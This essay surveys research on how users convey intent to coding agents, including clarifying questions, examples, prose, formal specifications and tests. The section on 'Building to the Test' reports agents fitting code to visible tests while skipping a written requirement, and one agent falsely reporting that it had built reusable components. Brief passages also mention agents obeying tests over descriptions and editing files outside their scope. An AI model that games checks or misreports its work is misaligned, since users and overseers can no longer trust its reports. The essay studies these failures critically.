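Researchers tried such questions in programming by example before language models could write much code. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015), Mayer, Soares and colleagues tested two ways to help users choose among the programs that fit their examples. One let users browse the programs, and the other asked them about data that the programs handled differently. Both reduced errors without slowing people down. In *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (2020), Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues had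 users mark how the system should treat parts of an example, and showed them extra examples it generated. The 12 participants completed more tasks this way, and faster, than when they could only inspect and annotate the programs.

### TiCoder

These systems could often calculate a distinguishing input because their programs came from a small language. That is much harder for ordinary Python. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, had a language model propose the tests instead. Their system, TiCoder, works like this:

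1. The model writes candidate programs and tests (100 programs and 50 tests in the experiments).
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and scores each test by dividing the smaller of the two groups, those that pass and those that fail, by the larger. A four–four split scores 1, and a seven–one split scores 1/7.
3. It shows the user the test with the highest score, and the user answers yes, no or undefined.
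4. After a yes, it discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. "Undefined" removes nothing, and is the right answer to a question about, say, the square root of −4.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 up to a set number of times, ranking the surviving programs by how many of the remaining tests they pass.

Lahiri gives an example in which the user asks for the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder first asks whether [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3], and the user says yes. It then asks whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. The user says no, so TiCoder removes the programs that keep repeats.

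TiCoder's scoring can favor a useless question. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a test that gave an empty list to a function meant for non-empty ones. Of 80 different programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignores crashes, so it gave this test the highest score, 8/11. But the correct program crashed too, so the right answer was "undefined" and asking the question achieved nothing.

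To test TiCoder on many problems, Lahiri and colleagues simulated a user who answered from a correct solution. The table shows how often the program ranked first was correct, using OpenAI's Codex:

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 48.2% | 30.5% |
| One question, chosen at random | 63.2% | 48.4% |
| One question, chosen by score | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| Five questions, chosen at random | 71.9% | 57.8% |
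| Five questions, chosen by score | 85.9% | 84.5% |

One well-chosen question did about as well as five random ones. The first row shows a weak baseline, though, because any of Codex's programs could be picked, without using the tests to rank them. CodeT, which uses generated tests but asks the user nothing, scored 63.7% on MBPP and 58.5% on HumanEval. Its HumanEval score is higher than TiCoder's score after a single question.

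The later study tested seven models and let the simulated user correct a wrong output. Fakhoury and colleagues report the average gain of 46 points within five questions mentioned earlier, but the individual results in their paper average about 33. The two GPT-4 models gained between 16 and 22 points, because they were right more often to begin with.

### What happened with real people

Fakhoury and colleagues also asked 15 programmers to pick the correct program for three short Python tasks. Nine were in academia, though Lahiri calls the group professional developers. Each participant used a different assistant for each task. One assistant displayed five programs, four of them wrong. The other two first asked about two tests and removed the programs that contradicted the answers.

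| Assistant | Correct | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether each test should pass | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for each test's output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but with 15 attempts per assistant it amounts to about six or seven more correct answers. The rise to 64% wasn't significant, and neither were the differences in time. Both versions with questions significantly reduced the load people reported.

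The set-up favoured TiCoder somewhat. The researchers chose tests that were sure to remove at least one wrong program, so participants who answered correctly had only three or four left to compare. That alone would raise the success rate of guessing from 20% to at most 33%, so the tests probably also helped people to check the code. Participants also had the goal in writing, so the study measured how well they could recognise a program that met it. It gives little evidence about whether the questions would help people clarify a goal of their own.

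One task in a study by Fakhoury and colleagues was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone agreed when the assistant proposed that [1,2,4,6] should give 0, but half the participants typed 3 when it asked them for the output. An answer of 3 makes the system discard the correct program, and the system can't distinguish a slip from a different intention. Proposing an answer avoided the mistake here, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a wrong proposal of 3. They recommend letting users skip a question.

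### Questions in ordinary language

Many goals can't be reduced to a few inputs and outputs. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a model asks the user open questions or questions about unusual cases before doing the task. The tasks were recommending content, making moral judgements and deciding which email addresses a form should accept. People's answers often gave the model more information than prompts they wrote or examples they labelled, and they reported that answering took less effort. The questions also raised points they hadn't thought of.

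An interviewer like this has no set of programs to compare, so it has to judge which questions have answers that would change the result. Coding agents have the same problem, and they also have to notice that something is missing.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested this with 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each report to leave out most of the detail. The agents got either the full report or the shortened one, and could ask questions of a simulated user who had the full version. The table shows how they behaved when told that they could ask if anything was unclear, and when told that asking was critical to success:

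| Model | Missed a gap, "can ask" | Missed a gap, "critical" | Asked needlessly, "critical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |

When encouraged more strongly to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, while Qwen never asked. The shortened reports were often vaguer than real ones, so their gaps should have been fairly easy to notice. When the researchers required the models to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own.

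### How much do current agents gain?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested nine recent models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client who had the full requirements. A task counted as solved only if the software passed every test. The researchers varied the access to information for two of the cheaper models:

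| What the agent could use | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request and files only | 6% | 5% |
| Questions during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions helped greatly, but some of the gain came from learning technical details, such as how the tests would call the software and what format they expected. An agent that guessed these details wrong would fail no matter how well it understood the client's business.

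The gap between the last two rows suggests that the agents stopped asking too soon. By the end of the questioning, the client had fully explained an average of between 34% and 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on which of the nine models was asking. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% of the tasks.

Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers, which would fit Laban and Hayashi's finding that models keep relying on their early attempts when facts arrive one at a time. The agents may also have put off questions they should have asked first. Stronger models might do better, but the researchers compared the timing only for these two models.

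### When to ask, and about what

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the value of timing more directly. They removed a detail from each task and supplied it at a chosen point, without waiting for the agent to ask. On a set of tasks that involved using software tools, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was:

| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
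|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A task might leave out the goal, such as what kind of report to produce, or an input, such as which file to use. An agent can sometimes find the right file by searching, which may be why a late answer about the goal loses more of its value than a late answer about an input. The tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. Some of the averages also come from only a few tasks, and small differences between rows may be due to chance.

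On a different set of office tasks, agents could decide whether and when to ask questions, and they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A well-timed question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) contrast "What URL appears in the error message?" with a question about the internal state of a cache manager, which most people reporting a bug couldn't answer. They trained a small model to ask useful, answerable questions. A coding agent solved 36.8% of shortened bug reports with the small model's questions, about the same as with GPT-5's. The small model asked 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

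Users can also give wrong answers. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them, a check that a real client doesn't have. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 first drafts, and about 300 of those 561 were wrong, even though the simulated client had the complete requirements.

### What an interruption costs

An agent can decide whether to ask by comparing the time a question takes with the time it is likely to save. If the agent has a 20% chance of misreading a request, and a misreading would waste 30 minutes of the user's time, asking saves six minutes on average, which justifies a one-minute interruption if the answer resolves the ambiguity. At a 2% chance, the saving is only 36 seconds, and the agent should probably proceed and state its assumption.

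These numbers are hard to estimate. The agent studies use simulated users, who are always available and never get annoyed, so the studies can count questions but can't measure how much an interruption disrupts a person. TiCoder's participants weren't measurably slower with questions, but they were already at the screen with nothing else to do. Someone who has left an agent working overnight may not see its question until morning, which is a good reason for the agent to ask before starting.

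### Goals that change during the work

All of these methods assume that the user has an answer to give. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied people who graded a language model's outputs to set up an automatic grader. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Some criteria depended on the outputs they had seen, so nobody could have collected those criteria in an interview beforehand.

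Later evidence on this is limited, partly because simulated users don't change their minds. *SWE-Clar* fixes the client's requirements before the agent starts, and uses the final version of any requirement that a real client had changed. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) is closer to real work because the agent receives new instructions during each of its 75 tasks, but its simulated users also have fixed goals.

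In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, requirements did keep arriving. On average, 69.2% of those missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time, and the rest came later. The timing doesn't show whether clients had forgotten to mention a requirement or had only just thought of it. The difference matters because an earlier question could have uncovered a forgotten requirement, but not one that the client formed after seeing a draft.

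A concrete question can still prompt a decision. The user with the mailing list, for instance, may say that "Anna Berg" and "anna berg" are duplicates, then see in the merged list that the two entries had different email addresses and decide that entries with the same name are duplicates only if their addresses also match. Although the first answer was honest, it would have led a system like TiCoder to discard the program the user now wants. A system could allow for this by keeping the discarded programs, showing results early and letting the user take back an answer.

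## Which forms reduce misunderstanding when compared directly?

A person can clarify a request with an example, such as [1,2,3,2,4] becoming [1,2,3,4], or with more prose, such as "keep one copy of each number." Most studies test one form at a time, on different tasks and models, so they can't show which works better. Finding out requires an experiment in which people convey the same goal in different ways.

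### Showing and telling

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment with 208 pairs of people, who played an online game in which coloured shapes were worth plus or minus one point. Only the learner could move, and only the teacher could see the points. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. In the simplest games, one feature determined the points, so all blue shapes might be worth plus one. Harder rules combined features, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

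At the end, learners gave the value of each of the eight combinations of colour, shape and fill. Overall, language worked better than demonstrations, and the difference grew with the difficulty of the rule. The paper's regression implies that the odds of a right answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on rules that were too simple, though the evidence for this was weaker.

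Sumers and colleagues thought language did well because words like "pink" and "hollow" name the relevant features. A learner who sees somebody collect a hollow pink triangle has to work out which feature mattered. To test this, they ran the game with 284 new pairs and hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, who could still see which objects were worth points. Those who had to use language wrote things like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Demonstrations worked about as well as before. Three-quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, which a teacher can do without knowing what the good objects have in common.

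Someone asking an AI for surnames has a word for what they want, like a teacher who can see the features. Someone who can't describe their writing style may do better with a sample. Showing also moves effort to the learner, as demonstrators found the game easy while the people watching them found it hard.

Teachers who use language can still leave things out. In an earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects, "pink circles", but only later, if at all, mentioned that triangles were worthless.

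### Putting puzzles into words

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) had 323 people try to convey the rules of 400 of these puzzles in words. A describer saw the example grids and wrote instructions. A builder then saw only the instructions and a new input, and had to produce the right output. At least one description worked for 354 of the puzzles (88%).

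A typical description was less reliable than that figure suggests. Builders succeeded only about half the time, and even describers could solve the puzzle from their own instructions only about 75% of the time. Later describers could read earlier successful descriptions. No group of builders received examples instead of descriptions, though the paper cites another study in which most people solved over 80% of a selection of the puzzles from examples.

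In the successful descriptions, people told the builder what to expect in the grid or how to check the result about as often as they stated a step. They also often repeated a step in different words, apparently because they expected the first version to be ambiguous.

Acquaviva and colleagues also tested a program-search system, now mainly of historical interest, on 183 of the puzzles. It solved 18 from examples alone, at most one from words alone and 22 from both. The words helped it guess which operations to try, and the examples let it reject wrong guesses. Without extra training on artificial descriptions, it solved only 16 from both, so adding words didn't automatically help.

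### Labels, rules and prompts

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of conveying a goal that differs from person to person. The study asked 37 non-programmers to imagine that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral, and to build filters for the comments. Participants first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" so that the filters could be tested against their choices. They then had 15 minutes with each of three tools, one for labeling more comments, one for writing keyword rules and one for writing prompts for a language model.

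Prompts caught 20.5 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than labelling did, and 23.2 points more than rules. But overall accuracy was almost identical for all three, so prompts presumably also removed more comments that people wanted to keep. The best tool depends partly on whether users mind more about seeing unwanted comments or losing ones they wanted to keep.

Participants found prompts easiest when they could state a general preference, and labelling easiest when they recognized an unwanted comment on sight but couldn't say why they didn't want it. One participant worried that if the labelled comments all happened to mention Texas, the filter would remove anything about Texas.

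The prompts reached 95% of their best overall score within about five minutes, then stalled. To improve them further, participants often added examples of comments the filter had misclassified, or rewrote the prompt to look more like a list of rules.

### Prose against formal specifications

For code, the largest recent comparison is by Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*. They gave ten models 1,006 programming-contest problems as prose, as a formal specification for the Verus verifier, or as both. The table shows how often the resulting Rust program passed all the tests:

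| Model | Prose | Specification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 77.4% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 77.2% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| Average of all ten | 81.8% | 59.7% | 65.0% |

All ten models did best with prose alone and worst with the specification alone, but many of the failures had little to do with understanding the goal. Models often copied specification-only Verus types into the program, which caused errors even when the method was right. They had only one attempt, whereas a coding agent could fix many such errors after trying to compile the code. The prose was also a detailed contest problem, typically about 200 words long, so it left little ambiguity for a specification to remove.

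Other studies have had mixed results from combining prose with formal specifications. Ye and colleagues found that adding a formal specification to prose improved the programs models wrote in Lean, perhaps because Lean programs and specifications are written in the same language. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, started with formal specifications and found that adding prose made no significant difference. Their models also had to prove that each program met the formal specification, so prose could only help them find a program that did.

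Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini did far better with prose and well-chosen examples than with random examples alone, which favours combining the two forms. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) found that models got little general insight from solutions to similar problems, but benefited from concrete information such as input-output pairs and the names of functions they needed.

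We found no study that presents the same tasks to current coding agents as prose, as tests and as formal specifications, though one may exist. *SaltBench* (2026) comes closest in design. It varies whether the agent receives a formal statement of the task or writes its own, but the researchers have run only part of the experiment.

### What tests add, and what they displace

Several studies compare agents with and without tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handle a series of requests in the same codebase. Letting them see the tests for earlier requests raised results by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. These tests covered only behaviour that had to keep working, so they helped without making the new request any clearer.

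In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found a serious drawback when they had GitHub's Copilot agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework. The original program defined how the table should behave, so that part of the goal was unambiguous. Written instructions asked for a library of reusable parts instead of a single demo page. In some runs, the agent could also run 222 tests and see which ones failed, but it couldn't see the tests' code.

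The tests had to run on a demo page, because a library does nothing visible by itself. A good solution would build the demo from the library, but the agents could also put the working code straight into the demo.

| | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with part of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|
| No tests available | 148–189 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests available, with a warning that they weren't the goal | 221–222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 of 6 |
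| Tests available, without the warning | 221–222 | 5 of 6 |

The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never used them. In another run, GPT-5.5 put everything in one 1,758-line file with no library, then reported that it had built reusable components. The researchers confirmed the problem by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed because the demo had its own copy of the code.

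The tests made the table behave much more like the original, but the agents often neglected the one requirement that appeared only in the prose. Claude met both the tests and that requirement in four of its six runs with tests, so the two were compatible. The experiment covers only one task, with three runs per model in each row, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Executable specifications had a smaller effect in *CodeSpec* (2026). An agent using them had an average pass rate of 49.9% on 200 feature requests, compared with 43.4% for a simpler agent with the same model. It completed 28 requests, only three more than the simpler agent, and cost nearly twice as much. The agents may also have differed in other ways.

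### Layout or content?

Some improvements that seem to come from the form of a specification may come from the information in it. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) separated the two by having a model write tests for 30 faulty programs. The tests exposed 27 of the faults when the requirements were in a single paragraph, and all 30 when the same requirements were separate items with one test each. Asking the model to list the behaviours itself was no substitute for giving it the requirements.

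*SpecFirst* compared spec layouts on 50 tasks. Headed sections, free-form text and OpenSpec's format all beat having no spec, and headed sections did best. OpenSpec's formal wording, with "shall" and "given, when, then", therefore gave no advantage over ordinary headings.

### "Remove duplicates" in each form

Suppose the user wants one copy of each number, in the original order. A program written to "remove duplicates" could instead delete every copy of any repeated number, or sort the result.

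| Form | What the user writes | What it excludes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prose | "Remove duplicates" | Neither misreading | Which copies to keep, and the order |
| Longer prose | "Keep the first copy of each number, in the original order" | Both | Whether the original list may change |
| Structured document | "When a number occurs more than once, the function shall keep one copy" | Dropping repeated numbers | The order |
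| Type | A list of integers goes in, a list of integers comes out | Neither | Which copies to keep, and the order |
| One example | [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4] | Dropping repeated numbers | Whether to sort |
| Two examples | The same, plus [3,1,3] gives [3,1] | Both | Numbers that occur three times |
| Property-based test | On random lists, no value goes missing or appears twice | Dropping repeated numbers | The order |
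| Sketch | Keep each number with __ earlier copies, so that the first example holds | Both | Speed |
| Contract | The result has each input value exactly once, in order of first appearance | Both | Speed, and whether the original list may change |
| Prompt program | A signature, the two examples and a metric that counts exact matches | Nothing for certain, but both misreadings lower the score | Inputs unlike the examples |

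The first example doesn't show whether the program should sort the numbers, because [1,2,3,4] is already in order. The second shows that it shouldn't, because sorting would give [1,3]. A program that deletes only the second copy of each number would still fit both examples, but it would turn [5,5,5] into [5,5].

The longer sentence does about as well as the contract here, and anyone can write it. But its author has to realise that the order might be unclear, just as someone choosing examples has to think of a list that isn't already sorted.

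### Why combining forms should help

Prose can state a rule that covers every input, including ones nobody has thought of, and explain what the result is for. Examples can settle what the words mean in particular cases. Checks can catch mistakes by an agent that understood the rule. A program written from "keep one copy of each number" that also matches the [3,1,3] example and passes a test on random lists is unlikely to be wrong.

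The benefit is smaller if an agent derives the checks from the prose. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests for 165 applications from written specifications. The best agent's tests caught only 55% of the versions with a deliberate mistake. Yet programs the same agents built from those specifications passed up to 93% of the reference tests, so the agents had mostly understood what the software should do. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), three of the four agents wrote checks that accepted most violations, even when the researchers supplied situations that exposed them.

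### When the forms conflict

A user might write "keep one copy of each number" but give the example [1,2,3,2,4] → [1,3,4]. FlashFill would follow the example, but a language model could follow either, and the user may not find out which.

The experiments with impossible tasks showed that when a test contradicts the description, many agents follow the test unless their instructions give the description priority. No similar experiment with current models has turned up for prompts whose prose contradicts their examples. The older experiments with reversed labels tested examples against a model's habits, not against a written rule.

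*IHEval* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. It gave models a formatting rule, and their performance fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more of the earlier conversation conflicted with the rule. An earlier reply that breaks the rule works much like a bad example, so examples can probably weaken a written rule without overriding it completely.

Models also tend not to mention the conflict. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested five small and mid-sized models on pairs of incompatible personas without indicating which took priority. The models often identified the incompatibility when asked directly, but their responses during the task rarely mentioned it and frequently favoured one side. Users can't count on a warning, so it makes sense to state in advance whether the prose or the examples should take priority.

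### What every form tends to leave out

Some requirements are easy to forget in any form, because people usually think about the result they want:

- Side effects. A function can return the right list but also change the original, which another part of the program still needs.
- Scope. An agent can write the function correctly and then tidy up six other files that nobody asked it to touch.
- Speed. Comparing every number with every other one works well for a short list but can be far too slow for a long one.
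- Security. If the numbers are customers' phone numbers, a program that saves each list in a public log would pass every example in the table.

Users can specify all of these if they think of them. A test can check that the original list is unchanged or enforce a time limit, and a spec can name the files an agent may edit. But there is no obvious end to the things a program shouldn't do, so in practice people rely on the agent to know most of them.

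People also leave out their reasons, which only prose conveys well. Suppose a charity wants to remove duplicates from its mailing list, and two entries for Anna Berg have the same postal address but different email addresses. The agent should merge them if the aim is to avoid sending two letters to one house, but keep both if the aim is to keep every working email address. It would have to guess from a list of examples without such a case, but would know to merge them from a sentence explaining that the charity wants to avoid duplicate letters.
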